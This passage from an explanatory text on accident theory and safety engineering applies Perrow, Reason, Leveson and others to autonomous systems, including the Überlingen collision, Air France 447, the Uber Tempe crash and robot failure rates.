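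These replies leave Perrow's third premise unproven, but they suggest that high-reliability organisations succeed partly by creating slack, which Perrow would expect to help.

### Plain mismanagement

A simpler objection to the conclusion that some accidents are inevitable is that managers could have prevented many of the most famous ones. Perrow largely accepts this. He attributes the Chernobyl, Fukushima and Bhopal disasters, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and BP's Gulf of Mexico spill to management failures that complexity and coupling made worse. Fukushima's operator admitted in 2012 that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

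The theory may not fit even its main example, Three Mile Island, as the title of Hopkins (2001), *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, suggests. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That plant was running at only about 9% of capacity, and the operators found the fault before it damaged the core. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos urging the company to warn other plants, but it did so only after Three Mile Island. An engineer at another utility had also described almost the same sequence in a report that reached the regulator and the manufacturer.

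Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. The regulator received about 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and the manufacturer's staff had other urgent work. Some of its experts also opposed the new advice because they feared it would overfill the pressuriser. Even a well-informed operator would have had to recognise which kind of accident was happening before the advice could help.

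This reply is only partly convincing. It explains why the operators did not foresee the accident, but the manufacturer had a specific warning from an event in a similar reactor.

### When redundancy helps and when it harms

*Redundancy* means providing a second way to perform a function in case the first fails. Suppose a robot's person detector misses one person in 100 and stops the robot needlessly at one crossing in 1,000. An engineer adds a second detector with the same error rates, and the two make their errors independently.

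| Arrangement | People missed | Crossings with a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, and either can stop the robot | 1 in 10,000 | about 2 in 1,000 |
| Two, and both must agree to stop it | about 2 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A robot that stops when either of two detectors senses a person overlooks far fewer people than a robot with one detector, but it stops unnecessarily twice as often. The second detector is clearly worthwhile in a warehouse aisle, but it might do more harm than good in front of fast traffic, where a sudden stop could cause a collision.

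The second detector also helps much less if the same event blinds both. The designers of the space shuttle Challenger fitted its booster joints with two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first failed. In 1986 the first seal's failure led to the second's, and the shuttle was destroyed. According to Leveson and colleagues, the second seal had also convinced managers that they could safely fly in cold weather.

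Perrow argues that redundancy makes complex systems more prone to accidents because it adds parts that people must understand and maintain. At Three Mile Island, operators avoided one backup cooling system because they thought it would leak radioactive material. Advocates of high reliability theory, by contrast, praise redundancy. On aircraft carriers, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches landing planes.

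Leveson and colleagues think both sides are right about different systems. Redundant parts protect a loosely coupled system against random failures but not against design errors, since two copies of a program contain the same mistake. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or add interlocks. A 5-kilogram robot that moves at walking pace, for example, needs fewer backup systems than a 500-kilogram one. These alternatives are the best argument against Perrow's pessimism, because they can reduce risk without adding complexity.

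### Rival accounts and a delivery robot

Imagine a robot that carries groceries along city pavements. Before crossing a road, it waits on the dropped kerb, the short ramp between pavement and street. One rainy evening its camera blurs, so it stops on the ramp and asks a remote operator for help. A woman in a wheelchair is crossing towards it and cannot leave the road, because the robot is blocking the only ramp. The robot detects her and stays still to avoid hitting her. A car then comes round the corner and hits her.

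The example is invented, but *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) mentions real cases of delivery robots trapping wheelchair users in the path of traffic.

**Perrow** would look for hidden links. Rain blurs many robots' cameras at once, so they all ask for help together, and each one blocks its ramp for longer. The engineers who chose the camera may never have met the managers who decided how many operators to hire. The theory predicts more accidents as robots share more networks, maps and staff, and fewer if each robot can get off the ramp without help. It describes fleets well but hardly covers bystanders, because Perrow defines an accident by damage to the system. As Leveson and colleagues observe, an event could kill hundreds of people without counting as an accident under this definition. The woman's injury would not count if the robot were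 undamaged.

The psychologist James Reason traces the weaknesses behind disasters to mistakes that managers and organisations made long before the emergency. Each disaster has many causes, all necessary but none sufficient alone, and front-line workers often supply only the last one. In his model, a system has several layers of defence, and an accident happens when the gaps in all of them line up. The delivery robot's layers include its camera, its rule for choosing a waiting place and its remote operator.

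Reason's account predicts that repairing any layer will prevent some accidents, and that investigators will usually find weaknesses that are months or years old. The account fits robots well because their designers make many decisions long before a robot meets anyone on the street. It works less well when a defence causes the harm, as when the robot stayed still to protect the woman and so kept her in the road.

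The Danish engineer Jens **Rasmussen** explained accidents by how a system changes over time. He argued that pressure to save money and effort gradually moves everyday work towards the boundary of what is safe. Eventually a small deviation is enough to cause a disaster, and if one trigger does not occur, another will. He studied the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987, in which different people had made decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable. Each decision could look correct to the person making it, because none of them could see how it would interact with the others.

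The delivery company might begin with one operator for every five robots, then assign each operator ten robots and later twenty. Nobody gets hurt after either change, so each seems safe. Rasmussen's account predicts that waiting times and near misses will increase before the accident, even if the robots stay the same. It fits how companies run robots, but it cannot explain an accident on a robot's first day, before any drift has occurred.

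Nancy **Leveson** treats accidents as a problem of control. Engineers should identify the *safety constraints* a system must obey and make sure something enforces each one. Understanding Society's *System safety engineering*, a summary of her 2012 book, gives an example from the chemical plant at Bhopal, where the constraint was never to let a certain chemical touch water. Every controller, whether a person or a program, also needs an accurate model of the process it controls. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs and software both worked as specified. The software mistook a signal from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut down the engines.

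The delivery robot lacked the constraint that it must never block a person's way out of the road. Its software represented the woman as an obstacle, not as someone trying to reach the ramp. Under Leveson's account, such accidents will continue, however reliable the parts become, until someone adds the constraint and a way to enforce it. The theory therefore best fits accidents in which software does what its designers asked, and engineers have built a hazard-analysis procedure on it. But an analyst still has to think of the constraint beforehand, and the theory is hard to refute because almost anything can count as inadequate control after an accident.

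The sociologist John **Downer** argues that some accidents happen because engineers had good reasons to believe something false. Macrae cites Downer's work for the idea that such errors can extend to basic scientific theories and technical models, and that complex, innovative technologies make surprises more common. For example, the delivery robot's designers may have believed that a stationary robot is harmless, and hundreds of tests on wide pavements would have supported that belief.

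On this account, accidents can happen in simple, loosely coupled and well-managed systems, especially new ones, and should become rarer as engineers correct their beliefs through experience. The account fits many robots because they are new. It does not cover cases in which the company already knew of the problem. For example, once a wheelchair user has complained that a robot blocked a ramp, the company can no longer reasonably believe that a stationary robot is harmless.

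The accounts differ most clearly over remedies. If the company doubled its number of operators without changing the software, Perrow and Reason would both expect fewer accidents, because there would be more slack and a stronger layer of defence. Rasmussen would expect the improvement to fade as managers gave each operator more robots again. Leveson would expect the extra staff to help only if they could see the woman and knew the robot had to clear the ramp. Downer would expect little change if the operators also believed a waiting robot was harmless. The company could compare these predictions by recording how long its robots block ramps, how many robots each operator handles and what the operators do when someone is in the road.

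### Extensions to autonomous systems

Macrae combines several of these theories in a framework for autonomous and intelligent systems. He built it from 48 public reports on a single accident, in which an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The framework distinguishes five kinds of *sociotechnical* risk, meaning risk that arises from people, organisations and technology together.

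| Kind of risk | Where it comes from | Example from the Uber crash |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Links that let a problem spread | Failing to classify Herzberg correctly stopped the software from predicting her path |
| Organisational | Weak supervision and safety management | Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one |
| Technological | Limits of the design | The software delayed emergency action by one second in case of a false alarm |
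| Epistemic | Gaps in knowledge and learning | Operators often met pedestrians away from crossings, but the software still handled them poorly |
| Cultural | Shared values and assumptions | Uber assumed that one person could watch the system attentively for long periods |

The five kinds can reinforce each other. According to press reports that Macrae cites, managers wanted the cars to drive as many miles as possible, which contributed to the decision to use one operator. They also wanted a smooth ride, which encouraged the delay before braking. Uber had switched off Volvo's standard emergency braking system while its own software was driving. Keeping that simpler system on as a redundant safeguard would probably have prevented the death.

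Macrae calls the framework provisional, and one crash cannot show which of the five kinds matters most or whether all five will appear elsewhere. An investigator could probably find all five in any large company, which limits what the categories can explain.

Macrae also makes a more testable claim, that a company should not run more robots than it can learn from. At Uber, staff reportedly took several days to review some serious near misses, and a few days before the crash a manager recommended driving the cars no more than necessary. If he is right, companies with a growing backlog of unreviewed incidents should have more accidents per mile than similar companies that keep up.

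*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) applies high-reliability theory instead. Dietterich argues that people and AI systems doing dangerous work must together form a high-reliability organisation, a condition Paul Scharre had suggested for autonomous weapons. Where the people cannot meet that standard, Dietterich would not deploy the AI. His example is South Wales Police's use of face recognition, which identified 234 people with outstanding warrants but also produced 2,451 false alarms. Staff at a public event could check each alarm carefully, but an officer facing an armed suspect could not. An operator supervising twenty delivery robots may also struggle to check each alarm carefully when it rains.

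Dietterich also suggests that AI systems should monitor their human teams for overconfidence or inattention and have the power to halt operations. This would be useful where halting is safe, but the delivery robot had already halted and needed to move out of the way.

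## Human intentions and the robot's picture of the situation

A robot servant that can pour coffee into a cup can also pour it on someone's head. Ladkin gives two broad reasons why it might. The software may have mistaken the space where the head is for the place where the cup should be, so the person and the machine have conflicting pictures of the world. Or it may have located the head correctly but be programmed to pour there anyway, in which case their goals conflict.

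The two cases need different fixes. A better camera would help in the first case, but in the second it would only make the robot aim more accurately.

### Ladkin's four criteria

Ladkin proposes four criteria for tasks that people and machines carry out together:

1. The participants' pictures of the world are *coherent*, meaning that they do not contradict one another.
2. Everyone who needs certain facts to do the task knows their true values. Ladkin calls this the *mutual cognisance of relevant parameters*.
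3. No participant ever faces a safety decision that demands more perception, reasoning or time than that participant has. This is the *bounded-rationality* criterion, and it covers machines as well as people.
4. Every combination of the relevant facts that can arise has an explicit procedure for each participant. This is *procedural completeness*.

The second criterion is stricter than the first. If a person thinks a wet floor is dry and the robot's map also shows it as dry, their pictures are coherent but wrong. The pictures need only be as precise as the task requires. A pilot, for example, needs to know the airspeed only to within a knot or two.

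The third criterion, for example, limits how many warning tones a cockpit can have, because people can tell apart only seven or eight sounds at once. German regulations for dispatching trains by voice on quiet single-track lines breached the fourth criterion, obvious as it may seem. Ladkin's colleague Bernd Sieker found that some stages of the procedure had no explicit next step.

The four criteria fit the first coffee case better than the second because none of them covers goals. A designer could add each participant's goal to the facts the others must know. That would give the person a chance to duck, but it would not settle the conflict.

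Ladkin also accepts that the criteria cannot protect against a phenomenon that nobody has thought of. In January 2008 a British Airways Boeing 777 lost most of its thrust a few hundred feet above Heathrow, leaving the pilots very little time or information. The main suspected cause was a kind of fuel-system icing that engineers had not known about. Ladkin therefore recommends the criteria for analysing conditions that designers can anticipate.

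### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet under the same air traffic controller in Zurich, and both carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft and, if they are at risk of colliding, instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, found no technical defects in the aircraft and no evidence that either TCAS had malfunctioned.

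Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS alerted both crews to traffic. Seven seconds later the controller, who had only just noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. As they began descending, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. A copilot with no assigned duties on the Tupolev's flight pointed out the instruction to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft were descending when they collided at 34,890 feet.

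Everyone involved had the same goal of keeping the aircraft apart, but their pictures of the situation were not coherent. The controller thought he had solved the problem and did not know that the Boeing was descending too. Its crew reported the descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but he did not hear them. Ladkin argues that TCAS is bound to break the first two criteria in controlled airspace, because it starts changing the aircraft's heights before the controller knows.

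The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, to the right, when it was at ten o'clock, to the left. Ladkin suspected soon after the accident that this had made the crew think a third aircraft was missing from their display. According to RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, the official report later confirmed the suspicion.

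The bounded-rationality criterion is harder to apply. The controller was covering two workstations and two radio frequencies because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. He was also trying to arrange for a delayed Airbus to land at another airport, and the telephone system had failed. Maintenance had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he did not realise it was off. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone.

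The BFU nevertheless thought that one controller could normally have handled three aircraft safely. The controller was distracted by the faulty phone for longer than he had intended, and he gave the instruction to descend at least a minute too late to keep the required separation. The Tupolev's crew then had 36 seconds to deal with contradictory instructions, and they had never practised with TCAS in a simulator because their simulators did not have it.

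The Tupolev's crew had two conflicting procedures. Their operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions, with TCAS as an aid when the crew had no contact with a controller. Ladkin's fourth criterion, procedural completeness, should therefore also require that procedures agree with one another.

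The BFU identified the late instruction and the descent against the TCAS advisory as immediate causes, and the contradictory rules and the control centre's staffing as systemic causes. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted that it had not run controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

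The criteria describe the Überlingen accident well, but Ladkin developed the first of them while analysing it, so the accident illustrates the criteria more than it tests them.

### Mode confusion

An autopilot has several modes, and the same pilot action can have different effects in each. *Mode confusion* occurs when the crew are wrong about which mode the autopilot is in. It is one source of *automation surprises*, in which an automated system does something its operators did not expect. Ladkin treats mode confusion as a breach of the first criterion, because the pilot's picture contradicts the machine's actual state.

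Suppose the pilot then asks, "What is it doing now?" The pilot no longer has a false belief about the mode, so the pictures are coherent again, but the aircraft is no easier to fly. The pilot still has to work out the mode or disengage the autopilot, which Ladkin thinks is often best. Ladkin therefore needs the second criterion, which requires the pilot to know the facts that matter. In the 1993 Warsaw landing, for instance, the pilots might have taken off again if they had known why the aircraft was not braking properly.

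The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, shows that recognizing confusion may do little to prevent an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how ice blocked the tubes that measured the Airbus's airspeed. The autopilot could not work without this measurement, so the aircraft switched to a mode that gave the pilots more control and removed some protections. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to keep it flying. In the normal mode, the computer would have overridden any action that led to a stall.

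The crew knew that something was badly wrong, but the aircraft made it hard to find out what. Shortly before the crash, one of them said "we don't understand anything". The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid and the warning started again. At one point, one pilot was pushing his control stick forward while the other was pulling his back, and neither could feel what the other was doing.

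An alarm had sounded when the mode changed, so the pilots had in some sense received the relevant information. But it came among many other alarms, and they could not use it in time. A design can therefore technically meet the second criterion and still fail in practice because it does not account for the third.

### Instructions and guesses about people

The safety of an everyday instruction to a robot can depend on the surroundings, just as pulling back on an Airbus's stick is safe in one mode and dangerous in another. "Put the pan on the table" is harmless if the table is empty and dangerous if the pan is hot and a toddler is reaching for it. The person giving the order may not have seen the toddler, or may assume that the robot's software will account for the toddler. This matters for robots that use a language model to turn ordinary speech into actions, because people leave a great deal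 unsaid.

A fair test of such a robot would give it the same instruction in two scenes that differ only in the source of danger. Researchers would need to count both how often it carries out the dangerous version and how often it refuses the harmless one, because a robot that refused every order would get a perfect score on the first count alone.

A robot can also try to work out what people intend without an instruction. Zapata, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots*, tested this in a room where a person was about to walk to a couch and might trip over a ball. The robot's software does the following:

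1. It treats each object in the person's field of view as a possible destination.
2. It plans a route to that object as if the person were a robot, using only the obstacles the person can probably see. It repeats this for several directions of gaze because it cannot tell exactly where the person is looking.
3. It simulates the person walking that route in the full scene, including the obstacles the person cannot see.
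4. If the person hits something, it simulates the robot's own possible movements and looks for one that would make the person change course.

Zapata and colleagues ran 180 simulations and discarded 13 in which the software detected no intention. In the other 167, it assessed the danger correctly about 80% of the time. All the errors were false alarms, which made up about four in ten of its warnings. Inaccurate shapes in the simulator and noisy distance measurements caused most of them. When the software detected a collision, it found a response 85% of the time, taking three quarters of a second on average.

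The absence of missed dangers is encouraging, but some of the 13 discarded runs could reasonably count as misses, because a robot that detects no intention cannot warn anyone. The experiment also assumed that people always take the risky path, which makes danger easier to predict.

The trials with people were small. Six people steered a simulated walker with a joystick, and all avoided the hidden ball once they saw the robot. Another five walked across a real room while reading, with instructions to ignore a backpack on the floor. The robot moved next to the backpack in all five trials, and nobody tripped, although some were startled. These results suggest that the method can work in a simple room, but they do not give a reliable error rate for a busy one.

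False alarms cost less in this setting than in fast traffic, because the robot only moves a short distance across a room.

### The death in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 also relied on predicting where people were going. Macrae used the crash to illustrate kinds of organisational and technical risk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows the software's picture of Herzberg almost second by second.

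Herzberg was crossing the street with her bicycle at about 10 p.m. The road was dry and lit by street lights. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and signs on the central reservation directed pedestrians to it. But the reservation also had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. Herzberg's blood contained a high level of methamphetamine. The NTSB thought the drug might have impaired her perception or judgement, but it could not tell whether she had failed to notice the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake.

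The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors first detected her. The software then classified her as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between stationary and along the left lane |
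| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from the usual goal of objects in its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally follow the lane. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its previous positions. As a result, although the sensors tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds, the software never combined her positions into the path of someone crossing the road.

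Even if the software had classified her as a pedestrian, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing there, because its designers had not included jaywalking among the possible goals. It could have predicted the crossing only from her movement, and only if the classification stayed the same. Yet Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and its test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

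At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and it detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay in case of false alarms, to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within set limits on how strongly and suddenly the car could slow down. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

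Both of Ladkin's coffee cases therefore occurred in the same crash. For more than four seconds, the software had the wrong picture of the situation. Once the picture was good enough to show a collision, the software's rules against needless hard braking kept it from braking hard, even though everyone on the road would have wanted it to.

The designers had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's emergency braking as well. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. The operator was supposed to compensate for these limits. But the car gave no alert when the one-second delay began, so the person responsible for braking did not know that the software was delaying it. This breaches Ladkin's second criterion.

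The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip and spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards it. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber banned phone use and had a camera facing the operator, but its supervisors rarely checked the videos. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. The company had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Less than five months before the crash, it had removed the second person from its cars so it could run more of them, after introducing a tablet that made it easier to record events. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise,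 used two people.

### Removing one condition at a time

Herzberg's crossing passes the Counterfactual Test for a necessary cause, since the car could not have hit her if she had not been in the road. Her drug use may not pass, because sober people also cross outside crosswalks. A broken street light nearby almost certainly fails, because a police officer driving the car slowly under the same lighting could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away.

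The operator's inattention counts as a cause of the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start acting to prevent the crash. This estimate already allows for the bend before the crash site, where even a careful driver might not have seen her.

Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's braking system probably passes too. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movement with the system on, and the car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results with a real Volvo, which either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

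Uber simulated the crash with a later version of its software, which kept an object's previous positions and accounted for jaywalking. The simulated car began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit Herzberg. This result shows that the old design was necessary for the crash, but it doesn't show which of the design's faults was necessary, because Uber had changed several features at once.

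The braking rules are an example of redundant causes, because removing either one alone would have achieved very little. Without the one-second delay, the software would still have classified the collision as unavoidable within its limits and only slowed the car gradually. With the delay but without the rule against braking to soften an impact, it would have had only 0.2 seconds to brake.

Removing both, along with the limits on braking, might have saved her. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Full braking from 43 mph on that road would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly. The collision was unavoidable at that point mainly because of limits Uber had chosen.

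The effect of the company's management decisions on the crash is harder to test. A second person in the car might have noticed Herzberg or discouraged the operator from watching television, but that person's main job had been to record events on a laptop. Regular video checks would have helped only if the operator had used her phone on earlier trips and a supervisor had caught her. Both measures would have made the crash less likely, but nobody can show that either would have prevented it.

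The Tempe crash is good evidence that causes can combine, but weaker evidence that nobody could see the combination coming. Uber could tolerate weak software only if someone was watching the road, and the operator could look away for most of the trip without harm because the software drove well enough. Weak software and an inattentive operator were far more dangerous together than either was alone. This combination was not really unforeseen, because Uber had trained people to expect jaywalkers and had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the year before the crash.

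### Who gets the blame

Elish argues that after accidents like this, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had limited control over the machine. She calls such a person a *moral crumple zone* because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Her other examples are Three Mile Island and Flight 447. News stories about Three Mile Island emphasised human error, although the operators had been given misleading information in the control room. Reports on Flight 447 focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only later that Airbus had known about the icing problem and was already replacing the speed sensors. Within days of the Tempe crash, the police chief told a newspaper that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against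 the operator.

Elish thinks the way companies and regulators divide up the work makes this more likely. Regulators can certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly after monitoring for a long time. When the handover fails, the human appears to be the only faulty part because the machine has met its standard. The NTSB also cites research showing that people detect failures less well when an automated system rarely fails, so improving the software can make its supervisor less attentive.

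Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. One exception was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the case before it became widely known.

One could reply that other people's contributions to an accident do not excuse an operator's negligence. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, and the reply is stronger for Tempe than for her other examples. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with bad information, whereas the operator in Tempe was breaking a rule she had learned in training and could have taken control at any time by braking or steering. Elish wrote before the NTSB published its final report,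 when it was still possible that the operator had been looking at the car's touchscreen, but the recorded data later ruled that out.

But the same reply applies to Uber. If neither party's carelessness excuses the other, the operator and the company can both be fully to blame. Blame, like shares of causation in epidemiology, need not add up to 100%. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. That ranking does not follow from the Counterfactual Test, because several of Uber's design decisions also pass it.

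Elish's argument therefore does little to defend this operator, though it is still a strong warning to investigators. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, and it fired nine and gave the other nine more training. This did not stop another operator from watching television a few weeks later. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

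## System integrity when every part works as specified

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg braked late partly because its designers had written a one-second delay into the software. An engineer checking the delay against its specification would have found nothing wrong. Methods that find a worn wheel or a programming mistake may miss this kind of danger.

### Four ways to fall short

A *random hardware fault* is a physical breakdown, such as a seized wheel bearing or a dead battery cell in a delivery robot. Nobody can predict when a particular fault will happen, but engineers often know the average rate.

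A *design error* is a mistake that every copy of the product shares. For example, if a warehouse robot's program reserves memory each time it plans a route and never releases it, every robot running that program will eventually freeze, and so will a backup computer running the same program. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a paper on testing robot software, calls such missing or incorrect code a fault, which can lead to a failure.

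With a *wrong configuration*, a sound program runs with incorrect settings or data. The driverless truck that pinned a worker in 2019 had an altered program that marked her labelling area as free. A map can also become outdated when somebody moves a wall or repaints a lane.

A *functional insufficiency* is a limit in a system's specification or performance that causes danger even though nothing is broken. Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) describe such limits in *One year in a forest*. They drove a robot through a subarctic forest over a year in which temperatures varied by 60 °C, and used 64 km of recordings to test nine methods of estimating its position. Tall snowbanks and stretches of forest that looked alike made the methods much less reliable. Methods based on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could locate the robot on a map from another season. Methods based on cameras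 or radar often failed to do so, and sometimes failed even within a single season. A working camera may be unable to match a summer picture to the same trees under snow.

### What the safety standards cover

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, its adaptation for road vehicles, deal with malfunctions. They set numerical limits for random hardware faults. At the strictest of IEC 61508's four safety integrity levels (SILs), a function that works continuously must average fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

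Failure rates are less useful for design errors, because a mistake is either in the program or not. The standards instead prescribe how engineers must work, with more reviews and tests at higher safety levels. They also require engineers to assess a configuration change before making it. This protects people only if whoever redraws a zone on a warehouse map realises that they are modifying a safety system.

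Neither standard covers whether a function that works correctly is good enough for the place where it will operate. An automatic braking system could meet every hardware and software requirement and still mistake a child in a costume for a bush. The International Organization for Standardization therefore published ISO 21448, as a preliminary document in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. It covers functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse in road vehicles, and leaves malfunctions to ISO 26262.

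Guiochet (2016) argues in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* that IEC 61508 is hardly applicable to robots that work among people, because their behaviour is too uncertain. The standard also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at any safety integrity level above the lowest. Testing alone cannot show that these robots are safe, because nobody can guarantee that the tests include all the main situations a robot will meet in an unfamiliar place.

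### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

A numerical limit on failures depends on how much of the total risk engineers assign to the machine. The best-known limit in aviation allows each catastrophic failure condition to occur no more than once per billion flying hours. Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, a paper from 2000, traces the figure to European guidance for certifying large aircraft. The derivation is short:

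1. Large aircraft have about one fatal accident per million flying hours.
2. About a tenth of these accidents result from failures of the aircraft's systems, which gives one per 10 million hours. Human error, severe weather and other factors cause the rest.
3. A new type of aircraft has perhaps 100 system failure conditions that could each cause an accident. Dividing the systems' share equally among them gives one per billion hours.

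The limit for each condition is 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. If each condition stays within this limit, the new aircraft's systems should cause no more deaths than the systems of aircraft already in service.

Harper points out that the argument assumes a human pilot who manages all of the aircraft's interactions with its environment. When the argument came into use, the systems mostly carried the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. If a pilot flew into a storm or misjudged a landing, the accident was counted among the nine tenths not attributed to system failures. An automatic system that generates its own commands can make the same errors, and the limit of one in a billion does not cover them.

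Suppose a machine takes over completely and, for simplicity, that the other nine tenths all depend on how well it handles its surroundings. The table gives fatal accidents per million hours.

| Who flies | System failures | Dealings with the environment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| A machine as good as the pilots | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| A machine with twice the pilots' accident rate | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
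| The same machine with parts ten times as reliable | 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.81 |

Every part of the machine in the third row meets the official limit, but the aircraft is almost twice as dangerous as before. Making the parts ten times as reliable hardly reduces the danger.

Engineers could try to correct the sum by adding the new errors to the list. If a machine can misjudge its surroundings in 900 ways, then 1,000 conditions share the whole risk of one accident per million hours, and each is again allowed to occur once per billion hours. But someone has to list the 900 ways and show that each is rare enough. For hardware, engineers can calculate a very low failure rate from the measured rates of individual components. Errors of judgement do not break down into components with measured rates, so their rates would have to be observed directly, and one aircraft would need about 114,000 years of continuous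 flight to complete a billion hours.

Harper considers it an open question whether anyone will ever be able to claim such a rate for a machine's autonomous behaviour, and uses the 1993 Warsaw accident to show why. The Airbus landed too fast after air traffic control gave its pilots the wrong wind speed and direction. Its wings were still carrying part of its weight, and the load on the wheels was uneven. The brakes and spoilers (panels that help slow an aircraft) were designed to engage only once the weight had settled, so they engaged too late. Harper argues that this delay was correct, because braking on unevenly loaded wheels could have sent the aircraft off the side of the runway.

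If he is right, the environment sets a minimum level of risk that better parts cannot reduce. Harper suggests there is little point in making internal failures rarer than about a tenth of that minimum.

### How often robots fail

Ground robots have always been far less reliable than aircraft. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, collected 44 examples of failures from 13 studies of robots for urban combat and for search and rescue. The robots averaged only 6 to 20 hours between failures, depending on how failure was defined. Most physical failures came from the control system or from the effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on objects. Among human failures, slips in carrying out a plan were more common than mistakes in the plan itself. Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, drew on ten studies of 15 models, including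 robots that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center.

Some of the problems Carlson lists were functional insufficiencies, although she did not use the term. For example, manufacturers had designed and tested effectors and chassis for a narrow range of conditions, and radio links did not reach far enough in cities.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on 96 robots that spent a day practising tasks such as packing phones. The robots had 30 faults in 660 robot-hours, or one every 22. Nineteen faults began with a computer or network problem, nine with hardware such as joints or batteries, and two with a robot that was not ready to start. In one case, four robots stopped within two minutes of each other because a computer had run out of memory.

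The interval of 22 hours is only loosely comparable with the 2004 figure, so it is weak evidence that robots have improved little since then. The newer robots worked under supervision instead of crawling through rubble, and the count of faults includes brief interruptions. In total, the faults took up 1.3% of the robots' working time. In one of the older studies, by contrast, 94% of failures stopped the task until someone repaired the robot.

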